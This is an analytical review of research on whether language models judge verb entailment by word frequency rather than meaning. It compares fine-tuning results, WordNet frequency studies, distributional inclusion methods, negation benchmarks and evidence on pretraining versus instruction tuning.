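All four models had a gap between their scores on consistent and adversarial items before tuning, and every kind of training widened it. The entailment-graph data had by far the largest effect on the three smaller models. Averaged over those three, tuning raised the consistent score by about 12 points and changed the adversarial score by less than a quarter of a point.

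This is the best evidence for the shortcut view, and it changes how one reads the earlier paper's results. In that paper, the tuned LLaMA-3-8B came close to the untuned LLaMA-3-70B. It caught up on the consistent items, scoring 85.2 to the larger model's 84.25, but remained 8 points behind on the adversarial items, almost as far as before tuning. Training on 11,000 pairs didn't give the smaller model whatever knowledge of verbs helps the larger one when frequency is misleading.

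RTE and MNLI widened the gap in a different way, mainly by lowering scores on the adversarial items, which fell by 3 to 4 points. Scores on the consistent items barely moved, falling slightly in three of the four cases. Neither dataset made these models better at Levy/Holt overall, so there is no gain to attribute to a shortcut. Some of the changes are also small. The gap for LLaMA-3-8B grew by just over a point after MNLI training, and Cheng and colleagues report a single score for each model with no margin of error.

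If models learn the cue from the data, stronger cues should widen the gap more. The entailment-graph data has by far the strongest cue and, as predicted, produced by far the largest gaps in the smaller models. But its training pairs also look more like Levy/Holt items than RTE or MNLI sentences do, which could make anything a model learned from them easier to apply to those items. Comparing RTE with MNLI doesn't help separate the two explanations, because RTE training widened the gap more for LLaMA-3-8B while MNLI training widened it more for the DeepSeek model.

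Mistral-7B shows the largest change, but its figures should be treated with some caution. The untuned model scored 69.78 on the full set of directional pairs in the earlier paper, but 65.31 and 57.23 on the two parts of that set in the later paper. The score for the full set would normally fall between the scores for its parts, as it does for the other three models both before and after tuning on the entailment-graph data. The two papers probably tested the untuned Mistral somewhat differently. If its scores in the later paper are too low, its 18-point gain on consistent items overstates the effect of fine-tuning.

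The tuned models can't be using frequency alone. A model that ranked items purely by their frequency difference would score 100 on the consistent items. It would rank the adversarial items exactly backwards, giving an AUC of about 31 on balanced data (1 − ln 2) and a gap of about 69 points. The widest gap in the table is 25 points, and every tuned model scored above 57 on the adversarial items, where guessing would give about 50.

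### What Cheng and colleagues infer

Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models use word frequency in place of inference, and that fine-tuning on NLI data makes them do so more. They think this can raise scores because entailments in these datasets tend to run from specific statements to general ones, and they support this with a comparison of verb frequencies in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings. But they argue that the shortcut misleads models whenever the more general word is the rarer one.

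They also say that tuning strengthens inference from rarer to more common predicates while "diminishing the ability to reason in the opposite direction". The scores after RTE and MNLI training support this, but those after training on the entailment-graph data mostly don't. After that training, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B did slightly better on adversarial items than before, LLaMA-3-70B did slightly worse, and only the DeepSeek model lost as much as 3 points. For this dataset, which has the strongest cue, it is more accurate to say that the models improved where the cue helped and changed little elsewhere.

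Cheng and colleagues don't test whether the consistent and adversarial items are otherwise equally hard, or whether their labels are equally sound. They also don't change a predicate's frequency while keeping its meaning the same, which would show more directly whether frequency was affecting the answers.

The tuned models' scores held steady after the name changes, and training on shuffled predicates failed. Both results fit the shortcut view as well as they fit the view that fine-tuning teaches inference. The shortcut view can even explain the fall in attestation bias, because a model that has learned a more reliable cue would rely less on memorized facts.

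Fine-tuning produced larger gains on the items with common names than on the original items, especially for LLaMA-3-70B, which gained 7 points on the renamed items and almost none on the originals. It is harder to tell whether the shortcut view accounts for these larger gains, because Cheng and colleagues divided only the original items into consistent and adversarial ones. The renamed items could easily be divided in the same way. If the 70B model's 7 points were spread evenly over both groups, they would be hard to explain with the shortcut view.

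Cheng and colleagues do acknowledge that their study is limited in scale. Because they lacked computing power, they tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only one large model, which took 21 hours to train on four GPUs. They say this restricts what they can conclude about very large models. Before tuning, the large model, LLaMA-3-70B, had the widest gap of the four, so size alone didn't keep it from relying on the cue. But tuning widened its gap by less than 2 points, compared with 10 to 17 for the smaller models. A model that already judges predicates well may have little to gain from a cruder method, but with only one model of that size, this is a guess.

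Newer work suggests that the frequency cue matters less outside Levy/Holt. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted whole classes of words from test items and measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept. One test removed every verb from both premise and hypothesis, which must have removed most of the frequency cue, although they didn't measure predicate frequency and weren't replying to Cheng and colleagues. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on the intact MNLI training data, kept 81% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, with accuracy falling from 87.8% to roughly 77%. A second RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on RTE, kept 85% on that dataset, although the RTE test has only 277 items. Eight large language models that the researchers had not fine-tuned kept between 50% and 79% on MNLI.

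This result means that most of what RoBERTa learned from MNLI works without verbs, which fits the tiny frequency differences Cheng and colleagues found in MNLI and the small effect that training on it had on the gaps they measured. It doesn't prove that RoBERTa ignored verb frequency, because a model can use a cue when it is available and still manage without it. In Levy/Holt, however, the premise and hypothesis usually differ only in their predicates. A model that relies on verb frequency can therefore gain far more from it there than in ordinary sentences, and researchers can detect that reliance far more easily.

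## The view that word frequency is a usable guide to entailment

If Anna whispered to Ben, then she talked to him. "Talked" also covers chatting, arguing and much else, so writers use it more often than "whispered". Many entailments likewise go from a specific verb to a more general and more common one, so on this view a model that favours hypotheses with more common verbs has learned something true about language. This bias is a crude version of one part of inference, so fine-tuning could strengthen it and improve the model's inferences at the same time.

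Cheng and colleagues accept part of this argument in their frequency study, although they conclude that relying on word frequency misleads models. They took pairs of verbs from WordNet in which one verb, the hyponym, is a more specific version of the other, the hypernym, as "whisper" is of "talk". The hyponyms had an average frequency of 4.13 and the hypernyms 12.18, on the same scale as the study's figures for the training data. The researchers therefore treat frequency as a proxy for generality.

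They also counted hypernyms and hyponyms in two of their datasets. In the entailed pairs of Levy/Holt, hypotheses contained the hypernym 92 times and the hyponym 65 times. In the other pairs, the counts were 56 and 101. The entailment-graph data had a similar pattern, with 93 hypernyms and 64 hyponyms in entailed pairs, and 31 and 61 in the rest. The counts differ in the expected direction, but 65 hyponyms in entailed pairs is surprisingly high, because a specific verb rarely follows from a more general one. Many verbs have several senses in WordNet, so some of the 65 may be pairs related only in a sense the sentence doesn't use.

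### How often the more common word is the more general one

A threefold difference in average frequency could come from a few very common verbs, so it would be more useful to know how often the rule picks the right word. In *More than just Frequency?*, Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021) took 106,397 pairs of English nouns from WordNet, such as "fish" and "cod", and tested several methods of deciding which noun was more general. The simplest method, choosing whichever noun occurred more often in a corpus of 1.9 billion words, was right for 73.19% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

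The table compares this method with three others on six sets of noun pairs. WeedsPrec compares the contexts in which two words appear. The entropy method measures how varied the contexts of a word's most typical neighbours are. Each figure is the percentage of pairs for which a method chose the right noun.

| Noun pairs | Word length | Frequency | WeedsPrec | Entropy of typical neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
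| English WordNet | 47.26 | 73.19 | 72.22 | 65.05 |
| GermaNet (German) | 56.14 | 73.66 | 74.01 | 70.38 |
| BLESS | 23.19 | 62.30 | 57.52 | 71.80 |
| EVALution | 34.86 | 68.96 | 64.22 | 59.63 |
| Lenci and Benotto | 52.42 | 76.48 | 77.02 | 62.66 |
| Weeds | 44.76 | 76.63 | 74.22 | 65.71 |

The two WordNet rows leave out compounds like "dog" and "lapdog", for which frequency was right more than 90% of the time. Frequency did worst on BLESS, a set built around 200 concrete nouns. *Embedding Words as Distributions with a Bayesian Skip-gram Model* (2017) reports an even weaker result on BLESS, only 5% better than chance, although frequency beat every other method on the paper's second set of pairs. So how reliable frequency is depends a good deal on the words tested.

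Bott and colleagues then sorted the WordNet pairs by how much more common the general noun was and cut the list into ten equal parts. Picking the more common noun as the general one was almost always right in the first seven parts. It began to fail in the eighth, where some of the specific nouns were more common, and was mostly wrong in the last two. This pattern follows by definition from how the method picks, but it also shows that the specific noun is the more common one in roughly a quarter of the pairs.

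The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's idea of a "basic level" of everyday categories, such as "dog" and "table", which children learn early and adults use most, offers a plausible explanation for these exceptions. Words get rarer below this level because they suit fewer occasions, and rarer above it because people seldom call a cat a mammal. In *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to verbs, assuming that "elongate" and "defenestrate" are below the basic level and "actuate" is above it. If so, frequency is a good guide to inferences from a specific verb to an everyday one, such as from "sprinted" to "ran", and a bad guide to inferences from an everyday verb to a more abstract one. The inference from "bought" to "acquired" is of the second kind, which would explain why that pair is adversarial.

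McKenna and colleagues also used the link between frequency and generality to fill gaps in entailment graphs, which can't support inferences about verbs they don't contain. If a text states that Arsenal obliterated Manchester United and the graph lacks "obliterated", the graph can't be used to infer that the teams played. The researchers used a language model to find the nearest verbs in the graph, such as "beat", expecting these to be more common and therefore more general. Replacing missing verbs in the premise raised recall by 16.3 percentage points on the directional part of Levy/Holt and by 25.1 points on a newer dataset called ANT, and precision rose too. Replacing verbs in the hypothesis made the results worse, as one would expect if the substitutes were too general, since a hypothesis needs a more specific substitute. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because a bias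 towards common words produced correct new inferences. But the method first searched for verbs with similar meanings, and frequency only influenced which of them it found.

Bott and colleagues skipped that important first step by giving their methods only pairs that were already related, so the methods only had to decide the direction. *HyperLex* (2016) set a harder test, in which people rated how strongly one word entails another on a scale from 0 to 10. It compared these ratings with each method's scores using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ratio of the two words' frequencies reached 0.279, higher than the other traditional methods in the first comparison, but human raters agreed with each other at about 0.86.

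The verbs in HyperLex are the closest match to the fine-tuning dispute. Frequency scored 0.239 on them when the method included a basic check that the two words were related, and only 0.091 without it. The check made no difference for nouns. A set of word representations specialised for similarity of meaning scored 0.629 on the verbs, even though its symmetric measure couldn't represent direction. So for verbs, people seem to have been judging mostly relatedness, and frequency alone is nearly useless for predicting that.

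### Why general words appear in more places

The link between a word's frequency and its generality may not be a coincidence. Many older methods for detecting entailment rely on the distributional inclusion hypothesis. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) summarises this as the claim that a hypernym's contexts are a superset of its hyponyms' contexts. For example, wherever someone can write "cat", they could in principle have written "animal". If the hypothesis were exactly true, we could tell which of two words is more general by checking which one's contexts include the other's.

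WeedsPrec turns this into a score. For two words $x$ and $y$, let $x_f$ be the weight of context $f$ for word $x$, for instance the number of times they occur together. Then

$$\text{WeedsPrec}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{f \in x \cap y} x_f}{\sum_{f \in x} x_f}$$

The denominator adds up all of $x$'s contexts, and the numerator adds up only those that $y$ shares. The result is the proportion of $x$'s use that occurs in contexts where $y$ also appears. If WeedsPrec$(x, y)$ is greater than WeedsPrec$(y, x)$, the method treats $x$ as the more specific word.

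For predicates, pairs of entities can serve as the contexts. Suppose a small collection of articles contains these counts.

| Entities | "was assassinated in" | "died in" |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, Dallas | 6 | 4 |
| Lincoln, Washington | 3 | 2 |
| Gandhi, Delhi | 1 | 0 |
| Einstein, Princeton | 0 | 8 |
| Napoleon, Saint Helena | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 20 |

"Was assassinated in" shares the Kennedy and Lincoln contexts with "died in", so its score for entailing "died in" is (6 + 3) / 10 = 0.9. The score for "died in" entailing "was assassinated in" is only (4 + 2) / 20 = 0.3. The method therefore correctly infers that being assassinated entails dying. The calculation doesn't compare the two totals, but the entailed predicate, "died in", is also the more common one.

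The two facts are related because a common word has more chances to appear in any given context. Suppose "bought" occurs 12 times with Google and YouTube, 10 times with Microsoft and Skype, and 8 times with Amazon and Whole Foods, while the rarer "acquired" occurs 3 times with the first pair, twice with the second and never with the third. All 5 uses of "acquired" are with pairs that also occur with "bought", so its score is 5/5, or 1. Only 22 of the 30 uses of "bought" are with pairs that also occur with "acquired", so its score is about 0.73. The method therefore wrongly treats "acquired" as the more specific word, only because journalists in this sample prefer "bought".

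Bott and colleagues found the same weakness in real data. WeedsPrec was about as accurate as frequency on the WordNet pairs and mostly made the same choices. WeedsPrec and two more elaborate methods were nearly perfect on the first seven tenths of their sorted list and mostly wrong on the last two tenths. The entropy method was less accurate overall but did better on those last two tenths, so texts contain some information about generality that word counts don't capture.

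There is also a mathematical reason to expect the overlap. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) uses a strict version of inclusion, in which the general word $y$ has at least as large a value as the specific word $x$ in every context. The sums must then follow the same order:

$$y_i \ge x_i \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i y_i \ge \sum_i x_i$$

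If the values are raw counts, comparing these sums is the same as comparing word frequencies. So if strict inclusion held, general words would have to be more common than specific ones. This supports the middle view, because frequency would then be a consequence of the meaning relation. But real usage routinely breaks strict inclusion, even in the assassination example, where "died in" occurs less often with Kennedy and Dallas than "was assassinated in" does.

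### How the cue may have entered the entailment-graph data

Entailment graphs generally rest on the distributional inclusion hypothesis, as Li, Weber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Cross-lingual Inference with A Chinese Entailment Graph*. The training data from Cheng and colleagues (March 2025) does too. They mention in a footnote that they scored their predicate pairs with a "Weeds similarity score", from the same line of work as WeedsPrec, and they used the high-scoring pairs as positive examples.

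If this score behaves as WeedsPrec does in the tests by Bott and colleagues, it would have favoured pairs whose second predicate was more common than the first. The frequency cue would then be partly a product of the scoring method. That would help to explain why the cue is so much stronger here than in MNLI or RTE, whose labels came from people. This is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues don't give the formula for their score, and nobody seems to have rebuilt the data with a different score to see whether the cue weakens.

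The scoring can't explain why the frequency cue is reversed in the negative examples, where premises tend to be more common than hypotheses. Cheng and colleagues made these examples by substituting predicates. If they substituted at random on both sides, premises and hypotheses should have been about equally common, so some further selection step must have favoured common premises or rare hypotheses.

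If the inference is right, it creates a problem for the view that fine-tuning teaches inference. Cheng and colleagues described the dataset as "free of the artefacts that plague human-constructed NLI datasets", but a model that learned from it to prefer common hypotheses would be reproducing, quite accurately, the standard a program had used to choose the positive examples. This is easier to reconcile with the middle view, since inclusion is a reasonable approximation to entailment, but people who hold that view also have to accept the approximation's errors.

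### Paraphrases and consequences

If frequency is a guide to generality, it should fail to predict entailment where entailment doesn't depend on generality. Paraphrases are the simplest case. "Anna bought a house" and "Anna purchased a house" entail each other, but one verb is more common, so a model that used only the sign of the frequency difference would accept the inference in one direction and reject it in the other. It would get at most half of such items right. The directional subset of Levy/Holt leaves paraphrases out, so this failure doesn't appear in the main results.

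Other entailments are directional without being generalisations. In the Google and YouTube example from the prompt, owning is a result of buying, not a broader kind of buying. McKenna and colleagues give further examples from ANT. If a laptop satisfied the criteria, someone must have assessed it against them, and if an audience applauded a comedian, they observed the comedian. The assessment came before the result, and observing the comedian is a condition of applauding, so neither entailment goes from one type of event to a broader type.

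The entailed predicate in these relations doesn't have to be more common. It can be, because one consequence often follows from many different events. People come to own things by buying, inheriting, building or being given them. But writers often leave consequences unstated. A reporter who writes that one company bought another has little reason to add that the buyer now owns it. Frequency in such cases depends partly on what people bother to write down. The WordNet comparison offers no evidence about these cases because it covers only hyponyms and hypernyms. Cheng and colleagues respect this limit and describe the link as one with "a particular variety of entailment".

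### Negation

Negation is a harder test because it reverses the direction of entailment. "Anna sprinted" entails "Anna ran", but "Anna did not run" entails "Anna did not sprint", which puts the specific verb in the hypothesis. A model that followed frequency would get the affirmative pair right in both directions and the negated pair wrong in both.

The newest studies of negation mostly test something easier than reversing an entailment between a specific word and a general one. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave seven small open models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim about the same event or a different one was true, false or undetermined. Three of the seven exceeded 85% accuracy on all the tests, but the verbs always matched when the events did, so the models never had to make that reversal. Yoon, Lim and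 colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent open and commercial models on question answering. In 37 to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer after the question was negated, for example answering "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. Recent models can evidently still miss a "not", but this result doesn't show how they handle entailment.

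The MoNLI dataset tests the reversal directly. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built it for *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* by replacing one noun in SNLI sentences with a hypernym or hyponym. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the labels. The dataset has 1,202 examples with negation (NMoNLI) and 1,476 without. Half of each group are entailments, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

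In the latest results, from *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026), two older models fine-tuned on SNLI, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, each got just 6.0% of the negated examples right. Two small Llama models without NLI training scored 43.5% and 48.5%, close to guessing. Extra pretraining on a negation task raised RoBERTa-large to 21.5% at best and the Llama models to about 50%. The largest of these models has only 3 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much stronger ones.

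A model that didn't understand the words would guess and score about 50%. A score of 6% means these models were wrong almost every time, so they must have been applying some rule about direction and ignoring the "not". In Geiger and colleagues' original experiment, a BERT model trained on SNLI likewise scored 94.4% without negation and 2.2% with it.

That rule was probably more than a comparison of frequencies. The more common noun is the more general one in about 73% of WordNet pairs, and MoNLI takes its substitutions from WordNet, so a model relying on frequency alone would probably score about 73% on the examples without negation. BERT scored 21 points higher. The comparison is rough because Geiger and colleagues used only words that occur in SNLI, where general nouns may be unusually common. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuned models can identify the more general of two nouns but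 fail to use that information correctly.

The failure was also easy to repair. SNLI contains only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, so the model had almost no chance to learn the reversal. When Geiger and colleagues trained it further on negated examples, it scored 90.0% on new ones with nouns it hadn't seen in that training and kept its accuracy on SNLI. MNLI has about 18,000 examples with negation in both sentences, but adding it to the original training had made almost no difference, presumably because few of those examples depend on the relation between a specific word and a general one.

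This gives the middle view some support, since the model had learned one part of inference and could later learn another. But reversal is common. Tan and Blanco cite an estimate that over 28% of sentences in books contain a negation, and other constructions have the same effect. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) quotes the linguist Bill MacCartney's remark that such constructions are "surprisingly widespread", and lists quantifiers, superlatives and the if-clauses of conditionals among them. For example, "Everyone who ran got a medal" entails "Everyone who sprinted got a medal", though neither sentence contains "not". Any frequency rule meant for ordinary text would need to detect all of these constructions.

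### Does a reliable proxy count as inference?

Researchers had a similar argument before large language models existed. In 2015 Levy and colleagues examined supervised methods for deciding whether one word entails another. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) summarises the problem that Levy and colleagues found. If the training data pairs "dog", "cat" and "cow" with "animal" and labels each pair positive, a model may learn only that "animal" is a "prototypical hypernym". It will then accept any word paired with "animal", related or not. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorization and proposed testing models on words that never appear in the training data.

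Roller and Erk found that the supervised model they examined had mostly learned to recognise words that appear in phrases like "animals such as cats" and "animals including cats". People also learn from these phrases that "animals" names a category, so the model had picked up real evidence about meaning, but only about individual words.

Shwartz and colleagues partly defended such methods. They agreed that a strict split of the vocabulary may produce a more general model, but argued that in practice a system has usually encountered one or both words of a new pair separately, so it is useful to know that "animal" is a broad category. The same defence can be made for frequency. A competent reader who meets "perambulate" for the first time may well guess that it means a specific, unusual way of doing something ordinary. Readers judge entailment by asking whether the hypothesis contains less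 information than the premise, and a broader word usually conveys less.

This is a good argument against the view that using frequency is always a mistake. But a reader also checks that the two statements are related. "Anna sprinted" doesn't entail "Anna said", however common "said" is. The directional subset of Levy/Holt doesn't test whether a model makes this check, because the two predicates in each item are always related. The random-premise items from the earlier study are a better test, and the tuned models still wrongly accepted many of them. A model would probably make errors like these if it judged how general the hypothesis was without properly comparing it to the premise.

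Readers also stop guessing from word frequency once they know the words. Anyone who knows what "acquired" means will accept that buying entails acquiring, however rare the word is. So if fine-tuning had taught the models about generality, they should have improved on pairs like this too. The three smaller models improved almost only on the consistent items, so they seem to have learned to use word frequency as a proxy for generality without learning more about generality.

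The makeup of the adversarial group could weaken that conclusion. The group may contain more consequences and fewer generalisations than the consistent group, because generalisations tend to follow the frequency cue. A model that had learned about generality would then have less chance to use that knowledge on the adversarial items. Cheng and colleagues could check this by scoring the models only on adversarial items whose verbs are a true hyponym and hypernym, such as "buy" and "acquire". An improvement after tuning would mean that the models had learned something about generality that frequency can't explain.

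*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would improve. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to identify relations between words from the internal representations of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. A model that fully represented the relation between "dog" and "animal" should support a correct answer in either order. But when the researchers reversed the word pairs and swapped the labels to match, the probes' scores for hyponymy fell by 0.24 to 0.29. The researchers conclude that the models favour hypernymy and represent direction unevenly. These models had no NLI fine-tuning, so the imbalance arose without it.

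## Whether the frequency habit comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning

Before NLI fine-tuning, the four models that Cheng and colleagues tested already scored 8 to 14 points higher on consistent items than on adversarial ones, so fine-tuning widened an existing gap. Pretraining is the most obvious explanation for the initial gap, because a model trained on so much text can learn which words are common. But Meta had already trained the two LLaMA models to follow instructions, and instruction data can include NLI questions. For those two models, we can't tell how much of the initial gap came from pretraining and how much from later training.

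The main evidence for pretraining comes from an older study of hallucination, in which McKenna and colleagues (2023) described both attestation bias and the frequency habit. They tested three models, all long superseded: Meta's LLaMA-65B, Google's PaLM-540B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. LLaMA and PaLM had received only pretraining, while OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 on instructions and human feedback.

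### Errors on random premises

A model's "entailed" answer to an ordinary Levy/Holt item may come from sound inference, a memory that the hypothesis is true, or word frequency. McKenna and colleagues devised the random-premise items to remove most of the sound inferences, and Cheng and colleagues later used them too. Only 9.6% of these items are true entailments, so an "entailed" answer to one is usually an error.

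McKenna and colleagues used these items first to demonstrate attestation bias. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailed" when it considered the hypothesis true, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times. GPT-3.5 answered "entailed" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it considered true and 18.8% of the others. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped (39.0% and 17.6%). Cheng and colleagues later reduced the bias sharply in other models, but by fine-tuning. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* argues that the bias does harm only when the model doesn't also remember the premise as true. A random premise is often false or obscure, so these items may show the bias at its worst.

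Names seem to trigger the memories. GPT-3.5 identified 92.3% of the true entailments on unaltered items, but only 55.3% when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with common ones of the same type. To test the effect of word frequency without interference from memory, they masked the entities, so that "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". GPT-3.5 then labelled only two hypotheses in the whole set true, and the other two models labelled 6.2% and 3.9% of them true.

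McKenna and colleagues combined this masking with random premises and sorted the items by which predicate was rarer in Google's scanned books, leaving out the third whose predicates were closest in frequency. The models were more likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when the premise had the rarer predicate, by a factor of 1.6 for LLaMA, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. The effect was weaker with the real names restored. The researchers suggest that models use memory when they can and rely more on the predicates when they can't.

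The accidental entailments weaken this result more than 9.6% suggests. Entailments tend to run from rarer predicates to more common ones, so most of the accidental ones should be in the group with rarer premises, where "entailed" is the correct answer for them. Among the unaltered Levy/Holt items with a clear frequency difference, 972 follow the cue and 220 go against it, so the cue gives the right label 82% of the time. If the accidental entailments follow the cue as often and the two groups are equal in size, about 16% of the items with rarer premises are true entailments, compared with less than 4% of the others.

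Suppose a model ignores frequency, recognises all of these accidental entailments and wrongly answers "entailed" on 15% of the remaining items in both groups. It would answer "entailed" on about 28% of the first group and 18% of the second, a ratio of almost 1.6. The 15% is invented, a higher error rate would give a smaller ratio, and no real model would recognise every accidental entailment. Still, correct inference probably explains some of the difference that McKenna and colleagues attribute to frequency.

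### The effect on ordinary items

Their second test avoids this problem because it uses items with the original predicates and labels. The table gives normalised AUC on Levy/Holt, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For attestation, an item is consistent if answering from memory gives the right label. For instance, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and any of these models would label the second statement true from memory.

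| Model | Attestation, consistent | Attestation, adversarial | Frequency, consistent | Frequency, adversarial | Frequency with names masked, consistent | Frequency with names masked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 | 55.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 47.3 |

Memorization affected the results far more than word frequency did. GPT-3.5 judged entailment very well when what it had memorized agreed with the label (a normalized AUC of 85.0) and little better than chance when it didn't (10.8). The corresponding gap for frequency was about 10 points for all three models (only about 5 points of ordinary AUC), and it grew to between 13 and 20 points when the names were masked. McKenna and colleagues add that word counts from books are a crude estimate of word frequency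 in the models' training data, which may have made the frequency habit look weaker than it was.

They also ran a small test on GPT-4, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 74.6 on the frequency-consistent items and 69.7 on the adversarial ones. Answering "entailed" every time would score 66.7 on either group, only slightly below GPT-4's adversarial score.

### What the choice of models can prove

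McKenna and colleagues conclude that the frequency habit originates in pretraining, because LLaMA and PaLM had it without instruction tuning. They add that GPT-3.5's later training didn't correct it. This is good evidence that a model can acquire the habit without fine-tuning on NLI data or instructions, but it doesn't establish how much of the habit in an instruction-tuned model comes from pretraining.

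Their results on RTE-1, the data from the first PASCAL competition, give a reason to ask whether fine-tuning contributes to the frequency habit. The frequency gap was 3.8 points for LLaMA and 6.5 for PaLM, but 34.2 for GPT-3.5, the only one of the three with training after pretraining. With names masked, the gaps were 12.3 points for LLaMA, 6.7 for PaLM and 30.5 for GPT-3.5. Frequency is a weak cue on this dataset, giving the right label for only 286 of the 533 items with a clear frequency difference. The three models differ in too many ways to attribute GPT-3.5's large gap to its tuning, but the results don't suggest that pretraining fixed the habit at one strength.

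McKenna and colleagues also tried Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had made by fine-tuning LLaMA. They found that both performed much like the original LLaMA models of their size and worse than LLaMA-65B, and left them out of the main experiments. An overall score can stay the same while the frequency gap changes, so splitting these models' results by frequency would have given a closer and more informative comparison than LLaMA with GPT-3.5.

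The frequency habit could also come from the prompt. Adding the four solved examples raised LLaMA's AUC on the development items from 56.6% to 65.0% and PaLM's from 61.5% to 80.2%. Two of the four are the inference from "drove" to "went" and its converse, which Cheng and colleagues also used. A model could have learned to prefer common hypotheses from these two examples, although that is very little to learn from.

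The newer models have wider gaps than the 2023 models. On balanced data, Cheng and colleagues found gaps of 8 to 14 points of AUC before NLI tuning, which correspond to roughly 16 to 27 points of normalised AUC. The 2023 models had gaps of about 10 points on unmasked items, and discarding the closest pairs should, if anything, have widened those gaps. Instruction tuning may have contributed to the increase, but so may differences in prompts, word counts or pretraining, and the two studies have no model in common.

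### Changing the pretraining data

A more direct test of the pretraining explanation is to change the word frequencies in the training text and see whether the habit changes too. Nobody appears to have done this for entailment, but *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did it for questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by comparing areas or by picking the country it has read about more often. The second method works fairly well because larger countries tend to get more mentions (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales), much as more general verbs tend to be more common. It gives the wrong answer for France and Brazil because the training text mentions France more often.

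Chan and colleagues trained small models with 163 million parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with example comparisons. Throughout training, they checked whether frequency, the order of the two names in the question or the true values best predicted the model's answers. Frequency was the best predictor at first. In the main experiment, its influence peaked after 200 training steps and had mostly faded by 1,000. This early effect was much weaker when they selected text so that all the countries appeared about equally often, and it nearly disappeared when they also evened out the example comparisons.

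This is the causal evidence that McKenna and colleagues lacked, although selecting text by country also changes what the text is about. The habit weakened over time, but late in training the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the country that appeared more often in their training text.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions in which the task was to pick the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. For country area, only the two larger of the four models eventually learned to compare the real values.

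These results make it more plausible that pretraining also produces the frequency habit in entailment, but comparing countries is a different task from judging verbs. Model size may also affect the two tasks differently, since the largest model Cheng and colleagues tested had the widest gap before NLI tuning.

### What later training can add

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether a different set of biases came from pretraining or fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases known from human psychology, such as the framing effect. Models should have similar biases if they share whichever source the biases came from, the pretrained base or the instruction dataset.

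The pretrained base mattered more than the instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, but the order was the same in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning can still change how strong a bias is. One of the 32 biases was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which closely resembles attestation bias. On invalid arguments, instruction tuning raised belief bias from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues think that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that fine-tuning brings out. They didn't test reliance on word frequency, but if it works the same way, McKenna and Cheng could both be right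 about where it comes from.

Another comparison suggests that later training can have a large effect. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) counts how often a misleading cue in the prompt made models abandon an answer they otherwise got right. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B abandoned the right answer in 11 of 3,173 cases (0.3%), and the instruction-tuned version in 5,953 of 12,686 (47%). Three other model families showed the same pattern more weakly. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the pretrained model abandoned the right answer more often (54%) than the tuned one (24%). These cues are hints about which answer to choose, and learning to follow instructions could easily make a model more responsive to hints without changing how it treats common verbs.

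None of these studies compares the same model's frequency gap on Levy/Holt before and after instruction tuning. Researchers could use OLMo-2's public checkpoints to track the gap from early pretraining onwards, which would settle most of this question for at least one model family.

### Word frequency in newer models

Research from 2026 confirms that word frequency still affects language models, but most of it concerns how rare words can make a text harder for a model to process. That difficulty alone wouldn't make a model prefer hypotheses with common verbs, because a Levy/Holt item and its converse contain the same words.

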